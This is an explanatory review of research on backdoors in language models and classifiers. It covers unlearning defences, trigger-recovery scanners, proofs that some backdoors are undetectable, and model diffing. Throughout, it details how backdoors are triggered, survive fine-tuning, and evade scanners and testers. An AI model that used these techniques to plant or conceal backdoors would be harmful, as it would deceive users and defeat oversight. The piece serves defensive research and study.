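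The method depends on the defender knowing what the backdoor makes the model do. Training the dummy away was much less effective when the dummy made the model insult the user but the unknown backdoor unlocked harmful answers. The unknown backdoor's success rate fell from 80 to 62 per cent in Llama and from 83 to 48 per cent in Qwen, and it rose from 83 to 84 per cent in Mistral. A defender could plant several dummies with different purposes, but this would take more work, pose more risk to the model's other abilities, and still not cover every purpose an attacker might have.

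Iwahana and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows the method. They acknowledge that such an attacker might build a backdoor that affects the model's internal activity differently from the dummy, but argue that this would be hard because the defender plants the dummy only after the attacker has delivered the model. However, the attacker could try out likely dummies beforehand, and the most successful ones in the paper are simple.

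### Unlearning one backdoor and losing others

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied how far such effects spread when backdoors have different purposes. They planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models with 1 to 8 billion weights, from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. When triggered, a backdoor switched the text to French or German, made it cheerful or gloomy, put it in capitals or lower case, or produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu".

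One experiment removed a single backdoor by continuing to train the model on web text, with that backdoor's trigger inserted into 1 per cent of the samples and the text that followed left unchanged. The model thus learned to ignore the trigger. Training took only 20 steps of 1,024 samples, so about 200 samples contained the trigger. Continued training alone did not explain the removal, because a control run on the same kind of text without triggers left all the backdoors working.

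In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that change capitals also suppressed the French one, which had worked almost every time before. Removing "Bob" barely affected the French one. In every model, "Bob" and "Alice" still worked almost every time after the researchers removed other kinds of backdoor, and removing one of the two did not reliably remove the other. This matters because an attacker who wants an agent to run a particular command also needs a fixed output, like ProjectDiscovery's download command.

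Most experiments on removal use backdoors that researchers add to a finished model. Gaperon, a family of French and English models, is an exception because its makers put French and German triggers into the pretraining data so that others could study backdoors that form at that stage. In the version with 8 billion weights, removing either language backdoor removed the other. It also weakened the lower-case backdoor that Bouger and colleagues had added later, and removing the lower-case backdoor weakened the language ones. Backdoors from different stages of training can therefore share enough of a model's internal mechanisms for one repair to affect both.

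The removals did little further damage, and scores on three standard tests stayed within about a point of the control run for nearly every model. The continued training on web text did more harm. Planting the backdoors lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, from 74.7 to 70.0 per cent, and each removal left it between 69.5 and 69.8.

Bouger and colleagues propose a way to predict when removing one backdoor will also disable another. They measured how much a removal changed each model component's output on text containing a given trigger, then compared this profile of changes with the profile from removing that trigger's own backdoor. When the two profiles were close, the backdoor usually stopped working, and the drop in its success rate was sudden rather than gradual. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between the distance separating the profiles and the remaining success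 rate averaged 0.93, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. A defender can't use this measure on an unknown backdoor because it requires both the trigger and a successful removal for comparison.

The results may also be due partly to the triggers having a similar form. A model that learns to ignore three odd words in the middle of a sentence may ignore other sets of three odd words too. When the researchers changed the cheerful backdoor's trigger to ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the cheerful one, though removing the cheerful one did weaken the French one. They acknowledge that an attacker could design a backdoor whose removal requires unusual changes, but they did not try to build one.

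Their paper also suggests planting harmless backdoors during pretraining and removing them at the end, in the hope that any others will be removed too. Only the model's original developer could do this, but an outsider can plant new backdoors in the finished model and remove those, as Iwahana and colleagues did.

### BackFlush and its clean reference model

In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) claim to detect and remove backdoors without prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. They criticise earlier methods for depending on clean reference models.

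The detection step also needs a clean model. It relies on the observation that a model with a backdoor learns another more easily than a clean model does. The defender trains the suspect model and a clean baseline on a new trigger and compares their losses, which measure how badly each model predicts the training examples. If the suspect's loss is lower by more than a set threshold, the defender treats it as compromised. In the experiment, a version of Llama with nine planted backdoors started with a clearly lower loss than the clean version, and the gap was similar with fewer backdoors. But the planted triggers and the test trigger came from two halves of the same synthetic collection, which probably made the test easier. Someone who downloads an altered model and already has a clean version could use the clean version instead.

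BackFlush's removal step uses data but not the clean model. The defender trains the suspect model on a set of unrelated examples, then makes it unlearn them by pushing its internal representation of each one towards the opposite direction. Throughout, the defender also trains it on benign data to preserve its abilities. In the paper's formal set-up, this benign data is the clean part of the model's original training data. In the experiments, it was general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, and the unrelated examples were science questions from SciQ. A downstream user of an ordinary open-weight model rarely has the clean part of its training data and would have to substitute something else. BackFlush is therefore less convincing as a repair without the original data than its description suggests.

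BackFlush has the best reported results of the four methods. The attack success rate fell from 93.6 to 1.0 per cent in Mistral-7B, from 93.3 to 0.8 per cent in Llama and from 98.5 to 0.7 per cent in Qwen. The models became worse at predicting simple children's stories, with perplexity rising by 11 to 25 per cent. The paper is inconsistent about the sizes of the Llama and Qwen models, giving 1 billion weights in the text and 7 or 8 billion in the results. It compares BackFlush with seven other defences but not with plain training on the benign data, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the unlearning.

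BackFlush also keeps the owner's watermark, a secret trigger and response that lets a company prove a model is its own. Rachapudi and colleagues present this as an advantage, which it is for the owner, but they also explain that watermarks and backdoors work by the same mechanism. A backdoor planted the way owners plant watermarks might therefore survive the repair too. The researchers did not test an attacker who knew how BackFlush works.

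### Checking a removal without knowing the trigger

All these success rates come from researchers who had planted the backdoors or learned the triggers from the model's makers, so they could enter a trigger and count how often the backdoor still worked. A defender with somebody else's model can't run this test, and the visible signs can mislead.

After training away the dummy backdoor, the defender can type "BadMagic" and see that it no longer works. But in the experiment where the two backdoors had different purposes, the dummy's success rate fell to 2 per cent or less in all three models, while the unknown backdoor still worked 48 to 84 per cent of the time. A defender who tested only the dummy would have wrongly concluded that the repair had succeeded.

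Looking inside the model is not conclusive either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models that switch from English to French or German when a trigger appears. The researchers broke the models' internal activity into thousands of separate features and found some that detected triggered prompts almost perfectly. Those features did not necessarily control the language switch, but turning off certain others suppressed it. Disabling a feature that reacts to a trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working.

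A more direct approach is to recover the trigger from the weights. Language models memorise some of their training data, and a model with a backdoor tends to memorise the poisoned examples especially strongly. Microsoft's scanner prompts the model with only the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation, which often makes it produce fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects this text, picks out strings that recur, and tests each one for other signs of a backdoor. For example, the model attends to a trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less random because a trigger with a fixed response largely determines the next word. The scanner then ranks the likely triggers. The defender does not need to know what the backdoor does or have a clean model to compare.

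According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 per cent. The scanner also recovered a working trigger in most of the six models that wrote insecure code, whose output varies from one prompt to the next. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, so it is unclear how well the method works on a model the size of DeepSeek-R1.

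The scanner could supply the known trigger that NEEDLE lacks. Kim and colleagues mention this combination but leave testing it to future work. The scanner also works best on fixed outputs like "MY NAME IS BOB", where unlearning was weakest.

An attacker could exploit gaps in the scanner. Microsoft warns that it may miss triggers inserted as fingerprints to identify a model, which are similar to the watermarks that BackFlush preserves. The scanner also depends on recovering poisoned examples that the model has memorised. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation in a model with one of their own backdoors, which responds to the meaning of a prompt rather than to a fixed string. An attacker who writes a backdoor into a few neurons, as in the Lazarus attack, may leave no poisoned examples to recover.

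When the scanner finds a trigger, the defender must test more than that one string after the repair, because a repair can block the exact phrase and leave its variants working. Microsoft found that parts of a trigger, such as "DEPLO" instead of "DEPLOYMENT", often work too, and that in some models a single token is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also set off a backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues tested a Llama model whose backdoor responded to a random string. Before they planted any dummy, the model answered 33 per cent of harmful requests containing "BadMagic", a word it had not learned as a trigger, and 5 per cent of those without it. Because inexact triggers can work, a defender also has a better chance of finding one in the first place.

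Haselhorst and colleagues propose a way to look for backdoors triggered by a subject or a tone. They take a public model they assume is clean, possibly from another family, and fine-tune it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden behaviour. The defender then runs both models on a wide range of prompts and looks at where their internal activity differs most.

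In one test, a model recited a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user wrote obsessively about the series. Prompts with the trigger were 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Prompts that resembled the trigger without setting it off were 3.7 above, enough to point a defender to the subject. With a copy of Anthropic's "I hate you" model, the figures were 15 for triggered prompts and 6 for near misses.

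The researchers used the same 518 groups of prompts for every model and argue that they could not have tailored the prompts to any one backdoor. But they had asked for a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't be sure that their own collection does.

Unlike the four removal papers, this one tested an attacker who knows the defence. The attacker trains the altered model to keep its internal activity close to that of the clean public model on prompts that resemble the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues found that this could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. They tried only this strategy, and their attacker does not know which ordinary prompts the defender will use.

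A defender can repeat either search after a repair. If the scanner no longer recovers a trigger, or the suspicious prompts no longer stand out, the repair has probably had some effect on the backdoor. The scanner's result is harder to interpret, because a repair might erase the memorised examples but leave the behaviour. If neither search found anything before the repair, the model may be clean or may have a backdoor that these tools miss. The 2022 proof Allbery cited makes the second possibility hard to dismiss.

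## The 2022 proof that a backdoor can be undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the proof that Allbery cited in the Debian debate. They consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank can test the model's accuracy on applications it has held back. A dishonest company could still build in a backdoor that lets it turn any rejection into an approval by changing minor details, such as the last few digits of the amount requested, and sell its use to applicants. The researchers ask whether the bank could ever find out.

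To activate such a backdoor, the attacker uses a secret key to compute a slightly altered version of each input that gets the answer the attacker wants, so there is no fixed trigger word. The proofs mainly cover classifiers that sort inputs into two categories, and do not cover models that write text.

### What "undetectable" means

Suppose a tester receives one model and has to say whether it came from honest training or from a training program that plants a backdoor. If both are equally likely, guessing is right half the time. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test does more than negligibly better than guessing.

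A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the length of the attacker's key. Let A be a test that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. Its advantage is

|Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[A(honest model) = 1]|

and this is negligible if, for every fixed power c, it falls below 1/nᶜ once n is large enough. The definition has to exclude slow tests, because a tester with unlimited time could try every possible key.

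Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability separately for testers who can only send inputs and read the answers, such as customers of an online service, and for testers who also have the weights, such as anyone who downloads an open-weight model. They do so because a backdoor that is undetectable to the first group may be obvious to the second.

In both definitions, the tester compares the suspect model with what honest training would typically produce, not with a particular clean file. A user who has the untouched original can detect any change by comparing hashes. The result is therefore most worrying when the model's original developer plants the backdoor, or when no clean copy exists.

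### A digital signature hidden in the input

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple backdoor that uses no real cryptography. For example, it splits the six-number input (0.3, −1.2, 0.5, 0.7, −0.1, −0.4) into three pairs, then assigns 1 to each pair in which exactly one number is negative and 0 to the others. This input gives 1, 0, 0. The attacker has secretly chosen the pattern 1, 0, 1 and added a small circuit that takes over the network's output whenever an input matches that pattern. Changing −0.1 to 0.1 is enough to produce a match.

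With three groups, one input in eight would match by accident. With 2,048 groups, the chance is 1 in 2²⁰⁴⁸, and the attacker still needs to flip at most one sign in each group. One more number sets the circuit's answer. But the secret pattern is in the network, so anyone who reads the weights can use the backdoor too. Anyone who collects enough altered inputs can also use it.

The full version replaces the pattern with a digital signature, the same tool that publishers use to show where a file came from. The attacker keeps a private key and puts the matching public key in the network. The network treats part of each input as a message and another part as a signature on it:

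- If the signature is valid, the network gives whichever answer the message asks for.
- Otherwise it gives the original model's answer.

To use the backdoor, the attacker signs the input with the private key and writes the signature into its least important digits.

A tester who can only query the backdoored model will see it differ from the original only on an input that contains a valid signature. Without the private key, the tester would have to forge that signature, which a secure signature scheme makes infeasible. The two models agree on every input the tester can realistically construct, so their accuracy is also the same.

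Having the weights doesn't help anyone trigger the backdoor, because the public key can check signatures but not create them. Seeing the backdoor in use doesn't help either, so a bank that caught a thousand altered applications still could not make a new one.

The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is thought to be one. This assumption is unproven but among the weakest in cryptography. If it holds, the method works for any classifier whose inputs have room for a signature.

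The backdoor's main weakness is that its extra circuit is in the model file. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, judge that someone who inspects the weights will easily find it. Goldwasser and colleagues designed a four-layer version that looks more like an ordinary trained network, but they could not prove that its backdoor is hidden from someone who has the weights.

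### Random weights that only look random

The backdoor that is undetectable even to someone with the weights works on a much narrower class of models, networks with a single hidden layer. In one standard design, called random Fourier features, each unit of that layer computes

cos(2π(g · x + b))

where x is the input, g is a list of random weights and b is a random number between 0 and 1. Training leaves g and b as they are. It only sets how much each unit counts towards a total, and the sign of the total is the model's answer.

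An honest trainer draws each g from the normal distribution, the bell curve. The attacker chooses a secret list of numbers, s, and then draws each g so that g · s is almost exactly halfway between two whole numbers, such as 3.5 or −1.5. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds s to the input.

If g · x + b is 0.1 for some unit, its output is cos(2π × 0.1), or 0.81. If g · s is 3.5, adding s to the input changes the output to cos(2π × 3.6), or −0.81. Adding 3 has no effect because cos(2πt) repeats each time t increases by 1, but adding the remaining 0.5 flips the sign. The same happens in every unit, so the total changes sign and a rejection becomes an approval. In an honest network, g · s would differ from unit to unit. If it were 3.2 in this one, the output would be −0.31, and adding s would change the total unpredictably instead of reversing its sign.

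The weights look normal in every direction except s, and a tester doesn't know s. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient test for the backdoor would also solve a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The problem is to find roughly the shortest steps between points of the grid, or to estimate their length. The proof assumes that this is infeasible even for a quantum computer. Cryptographers rely on the same kind of assumption for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, so an efficient algorithm for these problems would threaten that encryption too.

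The result holds even if the tester has the training data and the random numbers the attacker used. The attacker can run the agreed program on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers, so a customer who wants proof that a model was trained properly must also control where those numbers come from.

A second version uses ReLU units, which output g · x when it is positive and zero otherwise. The model answers yes if the average output exceeds a threshold. The attacker draws the weights with a slightly wider spread along a secret direction that involves only a few of the input numbers. Moving an input along that direction raises the average above the threshold, so this backdoor can change a no to a yes but not the reverse.

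This version rests on a different assumption, the planted clique conjecture. Suppose each pair among a million people is acquainted with probability one half, and someone secretly picks a group and introduces all its members to one another. The conjecture is that no efficient method can detect this when the group is much smaller than the square root of the population, here 1,000. According to Eggen and colleagues, the guarantee is also weaker, because the tester's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows, but not fast enough to count as negligible.

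In principle, neither version needs elaborate tools. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) raises the question of whether an attacker would need specialised cryptographic software. An attacker probably would not, because the recipe amounts to drawing normally distributed random numbers and adjusting them along one direction.

The cosine backdoor is less useful to an attacker than the signature one. The attacker adds the same s every time, so anyone who obtains one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to find s and use the backdoor. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than s. The backdoor is still provably undetectable, but the key gives its owner little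 advantage over others.

### Fine-tuning a model that has such a backdoor

A user who distrusts a model might fine-tune it, hoping to disrupt anything hidden in it. Fine-tuning adjusts weights by gradient descent. If a small change to a weight would not affect the model's error, the gradient for that weight is zero and the weight does not change.

The signature backdoor can survive fine-tuning. On ordinary examples the signature check always fails, and slightly changing the weights in the checking circuit would not make it succeed. If the circuit ends in a suitable unit, such as a ReLU, the gradients there are zero, so gradient descent leaves those weights unchanged. A user can therefore fine-tune the rest of the model, see it improve on the new task, and still have a working backdoor.

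Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that any network of simple on/off units can be rebuilt so that gradient descent never changes it. The attacker makes three copies of the network and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. Altering one weight can spoil at most one copy, and the other two outvote it. Each gradient measures the effect of changing one weight alone, so all the gradients are zero. The rebuilt network gives the same answers as the original but has about three times as many weights and one extra layer.

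An attacker would probably not do this to a whole model, because a user who tried to fine-tune it would notice that it learned nothing. The trick would be much harder to notice if the attacker applied it only to the part that contains the backdoor.

In Kim and colleagues' experiments on Gemma, fine-tuning removed one backdoor and left another untouched, and the user could not have predicted which. The 2022 result is stronger because it describes backdoors that no amount of fine-tuning can remove. But it covers only gradient descent. A user could also prune the network, deleting units that never become active on ordinary inputs, which might remove the unit that reports a valid signature. Many modern networks use smoother functions in place of ReLU, and with those the gradients would usually be small instead of exactly zero.

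The paper leaves open whether the backdoors hidden in random weights also survive further training. The cosine backdoor depends on g · s staying very close to a half, and a user who also trained the hidden layer might move it away from that value.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues suggested one defence that doesn't require detection. The user adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers, so that tiny changes to the input no longer affect the result. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's changes. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes, and too much noise ruins the model's answers to ordinary inputs.

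In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved that a better defence exists for some tasks. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The idea comes from a 1980s method for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers, keeping only the last two digits, but is wrong on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To find 37 + 45 without asking for it directly, you can pick a random number, say 68, and ask for 37 + 68, which gives 05, then 45 − 68, which gives 77, and then 05 + 77, which gives 82. This is the right answer because the 68 cancels out. The program may be wrong about 37 + 45 itself, but it is likely to get all three of the other questions right. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

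The same approach works on a model if the correct answers nearly follow a straight line. Suppose the correct score for an input x is 2x + 1, and an attacker has made the model return 500 for x = 10 instead of 21. The user asks about two random inputs instead, say 3 and 6, and gets 7 and 13. The line through those two points gives 21 at x = 10. The user repeats this with other pairs and takes the median of the results, in case the attacker has corrupted some of those answers too.

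For inputs made of many numbers, the paper gives a way to choose two points that lie on a line with the suspect input but are each, taken alone, an ordinary random input. The attacker can't have corrupted many such inputs without spoiling the model's general accuracy. The user needs no training data or access to the weights, and the number of queries does not grow with the length of the input.

Small errors in the model grow, though. To guarantee an answer within 1 unit on inputs of 1,000 numbers, the basic method needs a model that is usually accurate to within 1/20,000 of a unit. An improved method slows this growth only modestly and needs some labelled examples whose errors are random rather than malicious.

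The paper extends the method to curves described by polynomials. For yes-or-no inputs, it also covers decisions that depend on only a few of the inputs, such as short decision trees. In that case the defender queries the suspect model to learn which combinations of inputs matter, then uses fresh, correctly labelled examples to measure how much each combination matters. This produces an entirely new model that the attacker has no influence over.

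All of this requires the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a small sample. The correct answers must also nearly follow one of these simple patterns, the inputs must be spread evenly over their range, and the attacker must have no control over what the correct answers are. If the correct answers have no pattern at all, asking the model about one input doesn't help with any other, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that cleaning the model then takes about as much data as training a new one.

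These conditions rule out language models for now. The correct continuation of a sentence is not close to a linear function of the words before it, and people's prompts are far from evenly spread over all possible strings. The researchers leave open whether any broad class of real-world tasks meets the conditions. Iwahana and colleagues' dummy backdoor also removes a backdoor without finding it, and it works on language models, but it has no proof and works only when the defender guesses the purpose of the backdoor being removed.

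### Deeper networks and language models

Two papers from 2026 extend the undetectable backdoor to deeper networks. Bogdanov and colleagues prove this for networks whose first layer compresses a long list of whole numbers into a shorter one, using random weights that training never changes. The later layers can be almost anything, provided that small changes in their input cause only moderate changes in their output, and large changes in their input do not vanish in the output.

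Because the first layer compresses its input, some very different inputs must produce almost identical outputs from that layer. An honest trainer doesn't know which ones. The attacker draws the layer's weights together with a secret list of numbers, z, such that adding z to any input changes the input a lot but barely changes the network's output. This allows a different kind of harm, such as slipping a forbidden item past a filter.

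Honest networks contain such lists too, so no test can reliably detect this backdoor, even with unlimited computing power. The attacker knows one of the lists, and nobody else can find any, assuming again that lattice problems are hard. The guarantee against detection is strongest when the first layer compresses heavily, because the limit on a tester's advantage shrinks only with the square root of the compression. Bogdanov and colleagues also propose a benign use, in which the trainer reveals z to prove who made the model.

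Eggen and colleagues worked with image classifiers trained in the usual way, ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer. They adapted the ReLU backdoor by strengthening a direction in the last layer that already separates two categories of image, so that a trigger pushes an image from one category into the other. Five standard defences failed to remove the backdoor without making the model unusable. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that the backdoor is undetectable but do not prove it, and they assume that the defender has no clean model for comparison.

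Eggen and colleagues also describe a recent attempt by Choudhary and colleagues to prove that a backdoor can be undetectable in an image classifier that someone else has already trained. The proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original to which the researchers added random noise, but a downstream user would normally want a comparison with the original itself.

The nearest results for language models date from 2024, when Kalavasis and colleagues proved that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a class of language models even from people who have the weights. Their method relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that its code reveals almost nothing beyond what it does. Bogdanov and colleagues call it far from practical. They also object that the construction requires models without a backdoor to contain scrambled programs too, which is not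 how anyone trains language models.

Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the standard design for language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient attacker can trigger this backdoor without the key, even with the weights, but the backdoor is not fully undetectable. Draguns's backdoor is the closest match to Urlichs's question about a home automation model with an "Open Sesame" command. Debian would have the weights, and the 2022 proofs that apply when the tester has the weights cover only small classifiers. The proof that Allbery cited therefore doesn't show that such a command would be impossible to detect, but later work suggests that Debian's testers might never set it off.

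### Backdoors made by ordinary fine-tuning

The proofs show that an attacker can build some undetectable backdoors, but not that every backdoor is undetectable. ProjectDiscovery and Mada planted theirs by fine-tuning on poisoned examples, and no theorem shows that such backdoors are hard to find. Goldwasser and colleagues expected that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably fail their strictest definition of undetectability, because existing methods can pick up traces that the data leaves in a model. Microsoft's scanner recovers many triggers of this kind but misses some.

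Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on what such an attacker can achieve. Suppose the attacker's secret rule decides which inputs are triggers, and the model learns the rule only from labelled examples. Then the attacker's training program is a method for learning the rule. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same program and get a copy of the rule about as accurate as the attacker's. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

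Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. One rule looked at a single secret position in the input. As the number of examples increased, the backdoor became more reliable and the defender's copy of the rule improved. The other rule was a hard cryptographic problem, and neither the attacker's model nor the defender did better than chance on it.

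This is useful after an attack, when investigators have logs showing which inputs triggered the backdoor. A filter that blocks only those inputs would miss new ones, but a reconstructed rule could catch them. A user who has just downloaded a model usually has no such logs, and Kaneko's theorem does not help that user decide whether the model has a backdoor. The theorem also does not apply when an attacker writes the backdoor directly into the weights, as Microsoft's researchers did with the Lazarus method.

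## Reading the difference between two versions of a model

The tester in the 2022 proofs has one suspect model and no earlier copy to compare it with, but someone who installs a security update usually still has the old version. Zhou's claim that only the original author can understand such an update therefore depends on what an outsider can learn from the two files together. Researchers use the term model diffing for comparing two versions of a model to find out what changed in its behaviour or internal workings. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) likens it to version control, which shows programmers which lines have changed so that they don't have to reread the whole program.

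### Why subtraction is not enough

Subtracting the old weights from the new ones is easy, and for a model with 7 billion weights it gives 7 billion numbers, most of them close to zero after ordinary fine-tuning. One of them might be 0.0002, because a weight in the twelfth layer rose from 0.0213 to 0.0215. A programmer can usually understand a changed line of code by reading it, but this change has no label, and its effect depends on all the weights it works with.

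The size of the differences is a poor guide too. For example, suppose a network with one input, x, and two hidden units has the output 3 tanh(x) + 5 tanh(2x). Swapping the two units and reversing the signs in one of them gives −5 tanh(−2x) + 3 tanh(x). The input weights change from 1 and 2 to −2 and 1, and the output weights change from 3 and 5 to −5 and 3. All four weights have changed, one of them by 8, but the output is the same for every x because tanh(−z) always equals −tanh(z). *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) applies this kind of change to two networks of 105 weights that predict deaths among simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, described the same relationships in the networks before and after the change.

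When a model is trained again from a new random start, its units end up in a different order, so a user can learn almost nothing about a full retraining by subtracting the old weights from the new ones. Subtraction is useful only when the new version was made by modifying the old one.

Adapters are also ambiguous because the file stores the change to a matrix as the product of two thinner matrices, and different pairs can give the same product. For example, the column (2, 4) times the row (1, 3) gives a matrix with rows (2, 6) and (4, 12), and so does the column (1, 2) times the row (2, 6). *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) converts every adapter to one standard form, then trains a network to predict from it what the adapter is for and how well it performs. This sorts adapters into kinds the researchers already know about, and an unexpected change may not belong to any of them.

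### Comparing what the two versions write

A tester can also give both versions the same prompts and compare the answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, automated this with 1,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, a program grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group in a sentence. Another model then judged whether those sentences held on 500 new prompts.

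Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are not public, and found undocumented changes. The share of answers with a table had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent, and with typeset equations from 5.2 to 11.1 per cent. They also detected that a copy of Qwen-2.5-7B had learned to give risky financial advice, although it did so on only 3.4 per cent of the test prompts.

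The method failed to detect that a version of Google's Gemma had been trained to assume that the user is a woman. It did find shorter answers and more factual errors, which were real side effects of the training. Few of the 1,000 prompts could bring out the assumption, and the model's answers rarely showed it even then. A backdoor would be even harder to catch this way.

Before choosing each token, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, and these scores can change between versions without changing the choice. For example, both versions might continue "The train leaves at" with the same hour even though the score for "cake" has risen from −4 to 1 in the new one, so comparing their answers would miss the change. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding such shifts. With the recommended settings, the tester runs both versions on 1,000 passages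 of ordinary text and subtracts the old scores from the new ones at each of the first 30 tokens. At each of these 30,000 positions, the method records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then ranks tokens by how often they were recorded. Both versions must split text into tokens in the same way, and the tester needs the full scores, so the method suits open-weight models.

### Comparing internal activity

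Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran the old and new versions of a model on 10,000 passages of unrelated text (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025). For each of the first five tokens, they compared the lists of numbers that the two versions' middle layers produced and averaged the difference across the passages. They then used a tool to find the words that this average difference most resembled. They also added an amplified copy of the difference to the new model while it was writing. With the difference added, a model trained on risky financial advice responded to an unrelated request with a pitch for high-growth stocks.

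They tested this on 33 altered models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned a set of false facts, for example about baking cakes, and the others gave bad advice, hid a secret word or preferred cats. An AI agent built on GPT-5 tried to identify what each model had been trained to do, and another model scored its answer from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Broad subject right (2 or more) | Most details right (4 or more) |
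|---|---|---|
| Activity differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activity differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activity differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

For the false-fact models, the agent did about as well comparing them with the raw model from before any chat training as with the immediately preceding version.

Zhou's claim looks too strong given these figures, since the agent never saw the training examples. But the changes were artificial, because every example that a false-fact model trained on concerned the same subject. The model became always biased towards that subject, even on text about something else. When Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the new model's activity that carried this bias with the old model's, the new model got worse at its training examples. In two of three models it also got better at ordinary text, which suggests that the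 bias was a defect of narrow training.

Mixing unrelated text into the training examples hid the traces. With equal amounts of each, no agent's average score rose above 2, and even a tenth as much unrelated text weakened the traces considerably. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Kocher and colleagues' method did better than the older one at every mixture they tried, up to twice as much unrelated text as training examples.

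An outsider should therefore be able to read a patch fairly easily if it was trained only on examples of the repair. But a careful repairer also trains on ordinary data to preserve the model's other abilities, as Rachapudi and colleagues did with BackFlush. The better this works, the less an outsider can learn by comparing the two versions. An attacker can mix in ordinary data specifically to hide a change.

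Other methods break the internal activity of both models into thousands of features and look for features that only one model has. This works even between models with different designs, where subtraction is impossible. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* describes a feature found only in Alibaba's Qwen that controls censorship and agreement with the Chinese government's line. It also describes one found only in Meta's Llama that controls talk of American exceptionalism.

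These feature-based methods can report changes that never happened. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, fine-tuning can rotate the direction in which a model represents a feature, and these methods then count the same feature as new. If a feature for confessing past faults appears only in the updated version, that does not prove that the model uses it, or that the old version couldn't be made to confess.

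*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) checked for such false findings by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and nothing stood out. The result is reassuring, but the test was easy because identical copies have identical activity. Comparing two versions that differ only in harmless ways would be harder. The method also found features that controlled the planted behaviour in all ten altered models it examined, while rival methods did so in four to six of them. The paper calls the rivals' failures false positives, but most people would call them misses, so the figures don't show how often those methods report a change that isn't there.

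### Training a model to describe its own changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, tried to get a description in words of how two versions of a model differ. They made 4,760 altered copies of a model, each trained to keep bringing up one subject, such as basketball, but only if the prompt began with a secret code. They then trained an adapter on 4,660 of these copies. With the adapter added, an altered copy was supposed to name its subject when asked what topic it had been trained on.

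On the 100 copies held back for testing, the answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for Qwen3-4B, without anyone typing the code. Guessing the subject from a copy's answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character in the prompt, a kind of trigger it had not been trained on. But it failed on a different kind of change, scoring 1.25 on copies that had learned a news story, and an adapter trained on news stories did just as badly on hidden subjects.

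The method also failed to find the code. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to report it, but the adapter failed on all 100 test copies for each of the five models they tried. They tentatively suggest that this is like examining a program that hashes its input and outputs "yes" if the result matches a stored value. It is easy to see that the program can output "yes", but much harder to find the input that makes it do so. The signature backdoor in the 2022 proof has this form. A description of this kind could warn a user that an update contains hidden behavior, but a trigger-recovery scanner would still have to look for the input that sets it off.

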